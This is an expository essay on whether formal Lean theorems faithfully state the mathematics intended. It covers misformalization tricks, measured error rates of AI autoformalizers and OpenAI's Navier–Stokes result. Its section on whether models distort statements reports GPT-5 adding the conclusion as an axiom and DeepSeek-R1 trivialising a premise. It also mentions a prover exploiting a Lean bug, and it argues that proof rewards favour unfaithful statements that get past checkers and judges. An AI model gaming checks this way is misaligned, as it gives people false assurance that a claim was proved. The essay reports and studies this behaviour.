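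`evt_C` has the same hypotheses as `evt_A`, with the quantifiers swapped. For each point $y$ there must be some point $x$ with a value at least as large. The choice $x = y$ always works, so the whole proof is

```lean
fun y hy => ⟨y, hy, le_rfl⟩
```

It uses neither compactness nor continuity, and has nothing to do with maxima.

A prover given all three fails on `evt_B`, which at least suggests that something is wrong. It succeeds on `evt_A` and `evt_C`, and for both the kernel reports only that it has accepted a proof of the given statement. That result doesn't depend on how hard the proof was or whether it used the hypotheses. A pipeline that keeps every translation Lean can parse and prove will keep both, and Mohammad and Sheikh expect errors like `evt_C` to be the most common in practice because they remain provable.

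A system can make this worse if it tries several translations and keeps the first one it proves, because it will favour the trivial one. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) reports a related effect in a system that repeatedly revised its translations. One rule gave priority to progress with the prover, and it accepted changes of meaning that other parts of the system had already flagged.

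The example also exposes a weakness in Mohammad and Sheikh's definition of faithfulness. The definition assumes a probability distribution over all the formal statements that competent mathematicians would accept as expressing a claim. A translation $F$ is $\varepsilon$-faithful if a statement drawn at random from this distribution has at least a $1 - \varepsilon$ chance of being provably equivalent to $F$ in Lean with Mathlib.

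This definition sensibly allows for different ways of writing the same thing. But any two theorems of a theory are provably equivalent within it, because once both are proved, each trivially implies the other. Mathlib contains a proof of the extreme value theorem, and `evt_C` has a one-line proof, so Lean with Mathlib can prove that `evt_C` and `evt_A` are equivalent. The definition therefore counts the trivial statement as faithful, so sameness of meaning must be stricter than provable equivalence.

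### Below the statement

In most of these examples, a reader who knows Lean and Mathlib could find the fault in the statement itself. The author of a file can also introduce new definitions, and then the statement may look perfect. A perfect number equals the sum of its proper divisors, which are all its divisors except itself, as in $6 = 1 + 2 + 3$. Mathematicians have looked for an odd one for centuries, and this file seems to have found it:

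```lean
def IsPerfect (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d = n

theorem odd_perfect_exists : ∃ n, Odd n ∧ IsPerfect n :=
  ⟨1, odd_one, by simp [IsPerfect]⟩
```

The fault is in the first line, where `n.divisors` includes $n$ itself and `n.properDivisors` would leave it out. Under this definition 1 is perfect, because its only divisor is 1, while 6 is not, because its divisors add up to 12. With `n.properDivisors`, 0 would still count as perfect, because it has no proper divisors in Mathlib and a sum of no numbers is 0. Mathlib's own definition of a perfect number therefore also requires $n$ to be positive.

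Names in Mathlib can also surprise a newcomer. For example, `deriv` returns 0 wherever a function has no derivative, so `deriv (fun x : ℝ => |x|) 0 = 0` is a true statement in Lean, even though $|x|$ has a corner at 0 and therefore no slope there.

Adams, in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), points out that the error can lie deeper still, in a definition that another definition uses. His main case is Flyspeck, a project that the mathematician Thomas Hales led to formalize his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. The theorem that brings the main argument together in HOL Light, an older proof assistant, is

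```
import_tame_classification /\ the_nonlinear_inequalities
  ==> the_kepler_conjecture
```

The theorem consists of three names joined by "and" and "implies". To find out what `the_kepler_conjecture` means, a reader has to follow its definition through several layers. The theorem is also conditional on two hypotheses, which the project established elsewhere, one with a program developed in another proof assistant and the other in about 600 separate HOL Light sessions. The theorem alone is therefore not a full proof of the conjecture. Pollack notes that the reader can at least ignore everything used only inside the proof. That leaves the statement, any outstanding assumptions, and every definition on which the statement depends, directly or through other definitions.

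Notation adds another layer between the reader and the statement. The manual for Rocq, the proof assistant formerly named Coq, describes a notation as a rule that binds a piece of syntax to a term, and users can write their own. So can users of Lean:

```lean
def bound : ℕ := 3
local notation "π" => bound

theorem pi_is_three : π = 3 := rfl
```

Lean accepts the theorem, which is that 3 equals 3.

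In HOL Light, a theorem can be displayed misleadingly without any special notation. HOL Light writes "there exists" as `?` and "for all" as `!`. Adams created a variable whose name was the string `!y. y` and proved that some $x$ equals that variable, which is trivially true. HOL Light displayed the theorem as `?x. !y. y = x`, which a reader would take to mean that some number is equal to every number. HOL Light also leaves out the types of variables when it displays a theorem, so "any two things are equal", which holds in a type with only one element, can look like a theorem about every type.

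These tricks work because a checker and its user look at different objects. The checker works on a tree of symbols, and the user reads a line of text that a program produced from the tree. Pollack warns that people who don't understand how the two are related can't rely on anything the checker reports, however trustworthy its kernel. The computer scientist Freek Wiedijk examined this weakness in a paper called "Pollack-inconsistency". Kubota, in a mailing-list post, quotes his test, which is that a system should correctly read back the formulas it has printed. In symbols, for every formula $t$,

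$$\text{parse}(\text{print}(t)) = t$$

With some variable names, HOL Light prints a formula as text that reads back as a different formula. But even if a system's output always reads back correctly, it can still mislead. In his reply to Kubota, Adams imagines a system that prints "true" as "false" and "false" as "true", then swaps them again when it reads the text back. Every formula would read back unchanged, but people reading the printed text would misunderstand what had been proved.

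### Why the checker cannot close the gap alone

The kernel receives the axioms, a formal statement and a proof, but not the statement's intended meaning. Suppose two people each receive the theorem `le_sq`, that $x \le x^2$ for natural numbers. One had asked about natural numbers and the other about all real numbers, so the statement is faithful to the first person's question but not the second's. Because the file is the same in both cases, any program that examines only the file, including a better kernel, must give both people the same verdict on faithfulness and will be wrong for one of them.

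We could try giving the program the intended claim as well. If the claim is already a formal statement, the program can compare it with the theorem that was proved, as the tools in the Riemann case did with Mathlib's version, but somebody must have made sure that the reference statement is faithful. If the claim is an English sentence, the program has to interpret it, and its verdict becomes a judgement instead of a proof. Xu and colleagues ask separately whether each symbol stands for the right concept, whether each formal statement means the same as its source sentence, and whether the translation leaves out any claim. They use a language model to compare the translation with the source text, and much of their theory is about what happens when that model is wrong.

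Pollack allows that the gap might close one day, at least for mathematicians. If they did all their work formally, with agreed definitions of the basic notions, new conjectures would be formal from the start and need no translation. But someone who wants to know whether an algorithm will schedule their jobs well would still start from ordinary language.

### Faithful statements and faithful proofs

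People also call a formal proof "faithful" if it follows the same argument as the informal proof. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with a proposition from Euclid's *Elements*, that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides.

Euclid argues by contradiction. He supposes that the angles at $B$ and $C$ are equal but $AB$ is longer than $AC$, and marks a point $D$ on $AB$ so that $DB$ has the same length as $AC$. The triangles $DBC$ and $ACB$ then have two equal sides with an equal angle between them, so they are equal. But $DBC$ is part of $ACB$, and it is absurd for a part to equal the whole.

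Mao and colleagues give three proofs of a single Lean statement of the proposition. The first compares the triangle with its own mirror image and does not use $D$. The second, from earlier work, roughly follows Euclid's outline but leaves several of his steps to an automatic search. The third, their own, follows him sentence by sentence and adds a step he omitted, showing that it makes no difference which of the two sides is longer. Lean accepts all three and treats them as interchangeable, because it counts any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, a principle logicians call proof irrelevance.

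Mao and colleagues set five conditions for a faithful proof. The sentences of the informal proof, joined in order, must reproduce the whole text. Each sentence must contain a single assertion. The formal version of each assertion and assumption must be faithful. The formal steps must follow the order of the sentences, and each proposition that Euclid cites must appear before the step that relies on it. They call these conditions necessary but not sufficient, and they consider complete faithfulness impossible because Lean won't accept the gaps in an informal proof.

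Only the statement matters for truthfulness. A system that releases a checked theorem asserts that theorem, which is equally true whether the proof follows Euclid or uses a mirror image. If the statement is a misformalization, the proof doesn't establish the claim the reader had in mind, even if it follows the informal argument as closely as it can.

A faithful proof helps test a different claim, that somebody's written argument is sound. Mao and colleagues followed the first three books of the *Elements* line by line and found at least 52 gaps, including two places where the translated text cites the wrong proposition. An ordinary proof search would have bypassed them. Similarly, the checkers' acceptance of Alpöge's code for the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis supports the hypothesis itself, but it doesn't show that his four-page note correctly describes the argument in the code.

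## How often do AI-written formal statements miss their meaning?

Before anyone proves a statement, Lean can check that every name in it exists and every expression fits where it is used. A statement that passes "compiles", and a prover can start work on it, but it can still mean the wrong thing. To measure how often that happens, researchers have a model translate a set of ordinary mathematical statements into Lean, set aside the translations that don't compile, and compare the rest with the originals. People are slow at this comparison and don't always agree, so most studies give much of it to another language model.

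### Compiling and being right

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 227 statements from four university textbooks on real analysis, complex analysis, topology and algebra. The agent had to translate each statement into Lean but not prove it. It could get a draft from a specialised model, look up names in Mathlib, and run its attempts through Lean to see the error messages. GPT-5.2 itself and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then each scored the faithfulness of every compiling translation from 0 to 10, and a translation passed if both scores were at least 9.

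Of the 227 translations, 198 compiled (87.2%) and 131 passed (57.7%). An expert then audited a random sample of 70 translations that had passed and agreed with the two judges on 67. Three reviewers, working blind, read all 67 translations that had compiled but failed. A majority of them found 54 unfaithful and 13 faithful, so the judges were more often too strict than too lenient. The audits imply that about 30% of the agent's compiling translations were unfaithful. This counts the 54 confirmed errors and perhaps 6 more among the translations that passed.

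Some of these errors are hard to see. In one textbook statement, a nonempty set of square matrices that contains the product of any two of its members and the inverse of each must also contain the identity matrix. The agent's version matches this line by line, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets both conditions but lacks the identity, so the Lean statement is false. GPT-5.2 gave the agent's version a score of 6, Gemini gave it 10, and the three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

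Zhang and colleagues also ran the agent with every combination of its tools. With no tools, 54 translations compiled and 45 passed. With Lean's error messages alone, 203 compiled and 127 passed, so the number that compiled but failed rose from 9 to 76. An agent can respond to an error message by fixing the mistake or by changing the statement until the message goes away. In these runs the agent stopped as soon as Lean reported no errors. Its prompt told it to check the meaning first, but nothing enforced that. With error messages switched on, 82.9% of the runs that took one or two steps produced a translation that passed, compared with 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. Harder statements probably account for some of that difference, since they would take more steps and be easier to get wrong.

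### Two measurements of Aristotle

In *From 67% to 97%*, Igor Rivin (igorrivin, 2026) tested Harmonic's prover Aristotle on 823 problems from George Pólya and Gábor Szegő's *Problems and Theorems in Analysis*. Aristotle had to write both the formal statement and the proof. Lean accepted complete proofs for 97.6% of the problems, but only 67.3% of the statements were correct. If both figures are shares of all 823 problems, at least 30% of the problems ended with an accepted proof of a wrong or incomplete statement.

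The 97% in the title is the share of correct statements (97.4%) from Rivin's own system, in which several models reconcile their translations, not the share of accepted proofs. The post advertises that system and does not explain who or what judged the statements, so the ranking deserves some caution. The examples also vary in how badly they would mislead a reader. One problem was to show that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can balance any whole number in exactly one way, using both pans of the scale. Aristotle left "exactly one" out of the statement and proved only that there is a way. In the other two examples, it proved some preliminary results but never stated the main theorem, which a reader would notice much sooner than the missing "exactly one".

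Zhang and colleagues also ran Aristotle on 60 of their textbook statements. It returned 59 translations, of which 53 compiled, and at least two of the three human reviewers judged 47 of those 53 faithful. The error rate was therefore about 11%, compared with Rivin's 33%. The sample is small, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 23%, still below 33%. The two tests used different problems and probably different standards for an incomplete answer. The human audit is better evidence about undergraduate textbook statements, but neither figure gives a general error rate for Aristotle.

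### Graduate algebra

*LEAN-GAP* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes an ongoing project to translate into Lean all 1,966 exercises in *Abstract Algebra*, a graduate textbook by David Dummit and Richard Foote. The team had finished 430 at publication. Software transcribed the pages and models drafted the Lean statements with little human help. Comparing each statement with its exercise took the most work. The authors are mathematicians and advanced graduate students, and at least two of them approved each statement.

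They also tested six systems on the whole book. GPT-5, with one attempt per exercise, produced at least one compiling statement for 44.1% of the exercises. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used the same model but could retry after each error message, and it reached 95.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 then judged every file, including those that did not compile, and rated 45.1% of GPT-5's files and 51.2% of Codex's as faithful. The retries more than doubled the rate of compiling but raised the judged rate of faithfulness by only about 6 percentage points. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, error messages raised the pass rate far more, at least partly because a translation there had to compile to pass. Of all Codex's files, the judge rated 38.4% partly faithful, 5.8% unfaithful and 4.6% vacuous (a label that here includes statements whose conclusion is just "true"). Lee and colleagues did not calibrate the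 judge against experts, and they use its ratings only to compare systems.

The people made mistakes as well. To invert a product of group elements, you invert each one and reverse their order. One of the authors' hand-written statements inverted the elements but kept their original order, and Claude Opus 4.7 caught the error. Another error was in the textbook, where a proof exercise about $p^{n-2}$ allows $n$ to be any positive integer. Aristotle found a counterexample at $n = 1$, where Lean computes $1 - 2$ as 0, and Lee and colleagues added the missing condition $n \ge 2$.

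At the other extreme, *M2F* (2026), a paper on translating whole textbooks, reports a hand audit that found nothing to correct in the theorem statements used as proof targets. The audit left no statement-by-statement record, so its result is hard to compare with the others.

### Faulty benchmarks

Most claims about how well AI systems prove theorems come from benchmarks, which are collections of formal statements for a prover to attempt. Errors in these statements make the benchmark scores wrong.

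*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases the software certified a real defect, such as a counterexample to the statement. These totals count a problem more than once if it appears in several versions, so dividing them by the number of problems doesn't give an error rate. Half of the 398 defects (199) are uses of an axiom, or of a placeholder for a missing proof, in a single collection, ProverBench.

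Such defects can raise or lower a prover's score. The paper tested two provers on 20 problems that were impossible to prove as written, and neither solved any. After the statements were corrected, one prover solved 3 and the other solved 2. In ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, some statements were weaker than the originals and so easier to prove. Provers scored lower on a version with those statements repaired. A benchmark can contain both kinds of defect, so a plausible total score may hide two large errors that partly cancel.

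*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) audited 635 published proofs by two provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition and school problems. Every proof passed a check of the axioms it used, except for 11 Kimina proofs that took a shortcut relying on Lean's compiler. But an automatic comparison of the formal statements with the original wording flagged 15.2% of DeepSeek's test problems as mismatched. The statements came with the benchmark, so the prover didn't cause the mismatches. The comparison measures how similar two texts are, which is a crude test of meaning, but its result is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate that experts had found in earlier work.

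Careful human review reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection, started at Google DeepMind, of 7,559 formal statements, including 1,642 open research problems. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review each contribution. The project has still corrected 291 misformalizations, and in more than four-fifths of them the informal statement was accurate and the error was in the translation. Those corrections amount to 3.8% of the collection, but this isn't an error rate, because it counts only the errors that somebody found and the collection includes thousands of simple statements written to test definitions.

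Provers are good at finding these errors. DeepMind's AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements in the collection, and when people inspect its successes, they mostly find misformalizations. If a prover solves an open problem in minutes, the formal statement probably differs from the problem that mathematicians had failed to solve. The best-known example is Aristotle's proof of number 124 in a public list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, the formal version was weaker than Erdős intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. *Formal Conjectures* describes an unintended extra hypothesis that the proof did not need. The two accounts may be about different flaws in the same statement.

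### Newer models and the errors of the judges

Most of these measurements concern models that have since been overtaken. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues repeated their test with two much newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, giving each one attempt per statement and no tools. GPT-6 Astra's translations compiled in 94.3% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5's in 96.0%, both higher than the GPT-5.2 agent's rate with all its tools. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, passed 83.3% of the statements for each model. As a one-shot translator, GPT-5.2 had reached 20.7%.

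The remaining gap seems to be mostly due to grading mistakes. GPT-5.2, the judge, failed 54 of the two models' compiling translations. Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, reviewed all 54, and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed them again. They classified 4 as translation errors, 32 as mistakes by the judge, 11 as the result of defective textbook statements, and 7 as either judge mistakes or defective statements. In one case, GPT-5.2 had given essentially the same translation a 10 for one model and a 2 for the other. Some of the evidence for grading mistakes doesn't depend on any model's opinion, because Lean proved that nine pairs of translations with different grades were equivalent.

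The same judge looks worse on better translators for a simple reason. Say it wrongly fails a fraction $f$ of faithful translations and wrongly passes a fraction $m$ of unfaithful ones. If a share $e$ of a system's compiling translations is unfaithful, the share of failures that are real errors is

$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m)+(1-e)f}$$

Suppose a judge fails 10% of correct translations and passes 10% of wrong ones. If 30% of the translations are wrong, 79% of the failures it reports are real errors, but if only 1% are wrong, that share falls to 8%. A judge that was accurate enough to measure last year's models can therefore greatly overstate the error rate of this year's if they make far fewer mistakes.

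Errors found this way affect 0.5% of GPT-6 Astra's compiling translations and 1.4% of Opus 5.5's. These are minimum rates, since nobody reviewed the translations that passed. In the human audits, GPT-5.2 and Gemini missed roughly a tenth of the older agent's errors. If they missed the same share here, the true rates would still be below about 2%. But a better model's errors may well be subtler and so easier for an older judge to miss. Both models may also have seen the statements in training, since the textbooks are public, and Opus 5.5 reviewed its own work. Still, the improvement over GPT-5.2 is too large for any of this to account for it. Results on textbook statements don't show how the newer models do on research mathematics, where definitions are less settled.

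### Why the rates differ

| Study | Statements | Judge | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 agent | University textbooks, 198 compiling | Two models, audited by people | About 30% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Aristotle | Same textbooks, 53 compiling | Three people | 11% |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | Same textbooks, 214 and 218 compiling | GPT-5.2, then two newer models | At least 0.5% and 1.4% |
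| Rivin, Aristotle | 823 analysis problems | Not stated | 33% |
| Lee and colleagues, Codex | Graduate algebra, 1,989 files | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10%, or 49% counting partly faithful |
| Yang and colleagues, miniF2F | Statements supplied by the benchmark | Text similarity | 15.2% |

The error rate can depend heavily on what counts as an error. In graduate algebra, Codex was wrong about half the time if a translation that leaves out one condition counts as unfaithful, but about a tenth of the time if only unrelated or empty statements count. The stricter count is usually the right one for a person relying on a checked theorem, because a condition such as "exactly one" can be the main point of the question.

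The risk of mistranslation also depends on the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests models on conjectures about integer sequences, argues that these carry relatively little risk because they generally involve only whole numbers and elementary operations on them. A statement in topology can depend on a long chain of Mathlib definitions, any of which may differ from the textbook's. Some source statements are themselves faulty. Zhang and colleagues flagged 18 of their 227 statements as false as written or missing context. A model can be marked wrong whether it translates a false statement literally or corrects it without saying so.

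The evidence on AI judges is mixed. On the Aristotle sample, the pair of GPT-5.2 and Gemini matched the human majority in 54 of 59 cases. Human reviewers matched each other about as well, with pairs agreeing on between 76% and 91% of the cases. Lean showed that the human majority had itself approved at least three unfaithful translations. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems, asking about six kinds of defect in each. The model found 91% of the real defects, but only 24% of the defects it reported were real. A model like that is useful for choosing what a person should read next, but it can't replace the person.

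A second judge adds only limited assurance. Of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 passed in Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, Gemini also passed 1,309. Both judges may have been right, but language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *M2F* gives this tendency as its reason for not treating model reviewers as a guarantee.

### Do models distort statements to get a proof?

The unfaithful statements discussed so far could be honest mistakes that gave the model no advantage. It would be more worrying if a model changed a statement to make it easier to prove, which might also happen.

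The result alone often doesn't show which of these happened. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) altered one number or symbol in a theorem or its informal proof, then asked seven models to translate both. A faithful translator would copy the alteration even if it made the mathematics wrong, but the models mostly restored the original. For example, when a proof claimed that 4 equals $5^2$, the model ProofBridge wrote $2^2$. Models followed alterations to the theorem itself more often, but even there Gemini 3.1 Pro restored the original in 73% to 86% of the cases that could be classified. Gui and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards plausible, well-formed mathematics. Because the restored version is also the one that has a proof, a habit of correcting the user would look the same as a strategy for getting past the checker. A user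 whose question differs slightly from a well-known one could receive a checked answer to the well-known one.

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) looked for the strategic kind more directly. They define "formalization gaming" as an unfaithful translation that makes a proof succeed when it would have failed with a faithful translation. This definition requires no claim about what the model intended.

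The study used 303 logic puzzles in English, each with several premises and a conclusion that might be true, false or uncertain. The model had to translate the premises into Lean axioms and the conclusion into a theorem, then prove the theorem or its negation, or report that it could do neither. The model makes up every predicate and axiom itself, so no library restricts the translation. Listing the axioms used in a proof does little to expose an illegitimate one, because the legitimate premises are also axioms.

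Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. In one condition, the model chose its own answer. In another, they told it which answer to prove, once "true" and once "false", and allowed it to report failure. A third condition added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. If a model proved both answers to the same puzzle, at least one translation was probably unfaithful. They also had Claude Opus 4.5 classify the translations behind the accepted proofs that led to wrong answers.

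Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming when a model wrote both the statement and the proof. Between 87% and 99% of the outputs compiled, and models that could not prove the requested answer usually reported failure. On one of the two sets of puzzles, 7 to 11 of the 203 came out both true and false, depending on the model and the condition. Most of these had contradictory premises, and between 0 and 4 remained after the faulty puzzles were removed. The judge found that 95 of 124 wrong answers had faithful translations. Translations were unfaithful in 17 of the 49 wrong answers given after the hint and in 12 of the 75 given without it. The hint may have had some effect, but these numbers are small.

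Splitting the work into two steps changed the results. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, then received them back with instructions to supply a proof without changing them. GPT-5 added an axiom in 107 of 909 runs, and in 59 of these the new axiom was the conclusion itself. It tended to do this after a failed attempt. DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once, and its errors came in the first step.

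One puzzle shows both habits. Its premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and its conclusion is that the United States won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. A proof has to link Tokyo to those Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, couldn't finish the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom. The checker accepted the proof, but GPT-5 still answered "uncertain" and didn't claim success. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last summer Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. It had noted in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". This is the closest thing to strategy in the study, but "true" was the expected answer, and a person who knew where those Olympics took place might read the premise the same way.

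Comparing the two steps catches a new axiom like GPT-5's, but not DeepSeek-R1's translation, because nothing changed between the steps. The judge missed that translation too. In another puzzle, DeepSeek-R1 turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, and the judge rated the translation faithful even though the model's reasoning mentioned the change. An unfaithful translation that gives the expected answer triggers none of the warning signs, and Kim and colleagues could look for such translations only by sampling. They therefore found only that the kinds of gaming they could detect were rare in two models from 2025 that have since been surpassed.

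### What a reward for accepted proofs would favour

Kim and colleagues prompted already-trained models and did not reward them for accepted proofs. But developers often train provers by reinforcement learning, which rewards accepted proofs and makes the outputs that led to them more likely. This doesn't affect a statement that someone else fixed in advance, but when the same model writes both the statement and the proof, the reward also favors statements that lead to accepted proofs.

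Suppose a share $q$ of the model's statements are faithful, and it finds a proof for a fraction $p_F$ of the faithful ones and $p_U$ of the unfaithful ones. Among the accepted results, the faithful share is

$$\frac{q\,p_F}{q\,p_F+(1-q)\,p_U}$$

In an invented example, 90% of a model's formal statements of hard problems are faithful, but the model can prove only 5% of the faithful statements, compared with half of the unfaithful ones. Only 47% of the accepted results are then faithful. If training made the model's next statements resemble the accepted ones, with the same chances of success, the faithful share of accepted results would fall to 8% in the second round. This could happen without any intention to deceive, because keeping only the statements the model can prove favors the unfaithful ones.

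The effect depends on $p_U$ being larger than $p_F$, which is not the case for many errors. Dropping a hypothesis usually makes a statement false, so training would make that error rarer. It would make added hypotheses and weaker conclusions more common. The reward therefore removes errors that a failed proof would have exposed anyway and favours those that come with a valid proof. On easy problems, where the model can prove nearly every faithful statement, it gains little from an unfaithful one.

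The experiments support parts of this argument. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* warns that provers trained in this way "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward", citing DeepSeek-Prover-V2's use of a bug in Lean. A software bug is a different kind of loophole from an easy statement, so Zhang and colleagues' agent is a closer parallel. Its training did not reward it for compiling, but each run ended when its statement compiled, and that was enough to multiply the statements that compiled but missed their intended meaning.

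One remedy is to reward faithfulness too, using a model as the judge, but this also rewards any unfaithful translation that the judge passes. In the human audit, the judges had wrongly passed 3 of 70 translations, all from an agent that was not trying to get past them. Training a model against those same judges would reward it for producing more translations like these three, and the judges' measured accuracy would no longer apply to its output.

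## How can a true and correctly formalized theorem still mislead?

A faithful formal statement can still leave someone with a false belief. A well-known problem may have several versions, and people can mistake a proof of one for a proof of another. People can also overstate a theorem in the surrounding text, which a proof checker does not verify. Both happened with OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which the company announced on September 8, 2026.

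### Four statements under one name

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. For a fluid of constant density they are

$$\partial_t u + (u\cdot\nabla)u - \nu\Delta u + \nabla p = f, \qquad \operatorname{div} u = 0$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity at each place and time, $p$ is the pressure, $\nu > 0$ is the viscosity (a measure of internal friction), and $f$ is any outside force, such as the push of a stirring spoon. The second equation means that the fluid keeps its volume as it moves.

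Engineers use these equations to design aircraft, but for about 90 years nobody could prove whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

The mathematician Charles Fefferman wrote the official text, which asks for a proof of any one of four statements, A to D. Write $R(u_0, f)$ for the claim that a fluid with starting velocity $u_0$ and outside force $f$ has a solution that stays smooth forever with bounded energy. Then

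$$\text{A: } \forall u_0\; R(u_0, 0) \qquad\qquad \text{C: } \exists u_0\, \exists f\; \neg R(u_0, f)$$

where $u_0$ and $f$ must be smooth and die away quickly at large distances. B and D are the corresponding statements for flows that repeat in space, like a wallpaper pattern. A and B are about a fluid left to itself. C and D allow a smooth outside force, and whoever attempts the proof gets to choose it.

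C is weaker than the negation of A, which is that some smooth flow breaks down with no force, or $\exists u_0\, \neg R(u_0, 0)$. The negation implies C, because zero is a permitted force, but C doesn't imply the negation, so A and C could both be true. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes A and B as the versions that would give a proof and C and D as those that would give a disproof, so a reader could easily miss that C leaves A open.

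### What OpenAI proved

OpenAI assigned A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, 2026) restates the resulting theorem. For every viscosity, there is a smooth force, equal to zero outside a bounded region of space and time, that makes a fluid initially at rest break down. The motion is smooth until time 1, stays within a fixed region, and has bounded energy, but its top speed grows without limit as time 1 approaches. A solution that stayed smooth forever would have to match this one until time 1, so no such solution exists, which is statement C. OpenAI also claims D, presumably because a motion confined to a bounded region can be repeated in every cell of a periodic pattern.

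The agents took about 88 hours to find the argument, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to formalize and check it in Lean. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that the code is public, so anyone can repeat the check. The difficulty below arises even if the formal statement is a faithful version of C.

Any flow that preserves volume satisfies the equations for some force, because you can put its velocity into the left-hand side and call the result $f$. So it is easy to construct a flow that breaks down under an infinite force. OpenAI's system had to find one for which the individual terms on the left-hand side become infinite but cancel so precisely that $f$ stays smooth.

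Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, give a more readable account of the proof. They start with a vortex that almost solves the equations near the singular point. The error consists of a large stress term and a remainder that vanishes faster than any power of the time left before blowup. The companion paper, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), adds short bursts of oscillation whose average effect on the momentum cancels the stress. After further corrections, the remaining error is smooth and becomes the force in the theorem. Lei and Ren claim no original mathematics and call OpenAI's work a major advance on the prize problem.

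### Taking the force away

Constantin and colleagues asked whether a flow of this kind could still break down without its tailor-made force. They kept two features of OpenAI's vortex: a limit on how fast the velocity, averaged around the vortex's axis, can grow near the singular point, and perfect symmetry of the flow about that axis inside a small core.

They then required the force to be analytic, meaning that its values in any small region determine its values everywhere. Polynomials and sine waves are analytic, and so is a force of zero. OpenAI's force is not, because it is zero in some regions and nonzero in others. They proved that if an analytic force and its first two derivatives stay bounded, the speed does too.

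If the force is analytic, so is the velocity at each moment before the supposed breakdown. The flow in the core is symmetric and determines the flow around it, so the surrounding flow is symmetric too. Constantin and colleagues then zoom in on the supposed singularity. The contribution from the swirl disappears in the limit, and too little remains for a singularity to form.

So deleting the force from OpenAI's construction while keeping these two features cannot produce an unforced singularity. The result doesn't prove A, since an unforced fluid might break down in some other way. Constantin and colleagues also say that they have not verified OpenAI's proof and rely only on statements in its manuscript. *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (November 2026) rules out another class of singular flows that closely resembles OpenAI's, with or without a smooth force.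 It infers that OpenAI's singularity must depend on a very delicate mechanism, "if its result is true," which is surprisingly cautious wording given that a Lean proof had been published two months earlier.

### Is the force a loophole?

According to Scientific American, the Clay problem is solved as written but not as many experts imagine it, and some of them may feel that OpenAI used a loophole. Evidence from before the announcement suggests that people did think of the problem without a force. *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026), notes from a lecture by the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano, summarizes the question, without mentioning a force, as whether smooth initial data always lead to smooth solutions or can lead to singularities.

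But the permission to use a force comes from Fefferman's official text, not from OpenAI. He explained there that the four options give solvers some leeway while keeping the heart of the problem. The Institute judges proposed solutions mainly by that text, according to Wikipedia's *Clay Mathematics Institute*. Real fluids are also subject to forces. And the force in the theorem never becomes infinite, so OpenAI didn't get the infinite speed simply by putting in an infinite force.

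A critic can reply that no real force is tailored so precisely to a vortex. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) partly answers this by showing that some smooth force that causes a breakdown lies arbitrarily close to any given smooth force, as long as the measure of closeness isn't too strict. The proof takes any smooth flow, alters it so that the fluid is still in one tiny region, and puts a shrunken copy of OpenAI's vortex there. A small change to the force makes up for the alteration.

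Such forces could still be rare, just as fractions are. There is a fraction as close as you like to any number, but a number picked at random is almost never a fraction. It is also hard to say what the distinction between smooth and analytic forces means for a real fluid, since no measurement could tell them apart.

The defenders seem to be right about the prize, since a proof of C is one of the four answers that Fefferman asked for. But whether a fluid can break down with no outside force acting on it remains open, so the critics seem to be right about the larger question. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* reports that the Institute will consider an award only after a solution has appeared in an approved publication, survived at least two years of scrutiny and gained broad acceptance. That rules out a prize before late 2028, and OpenAI doesn't intend to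 claim it.

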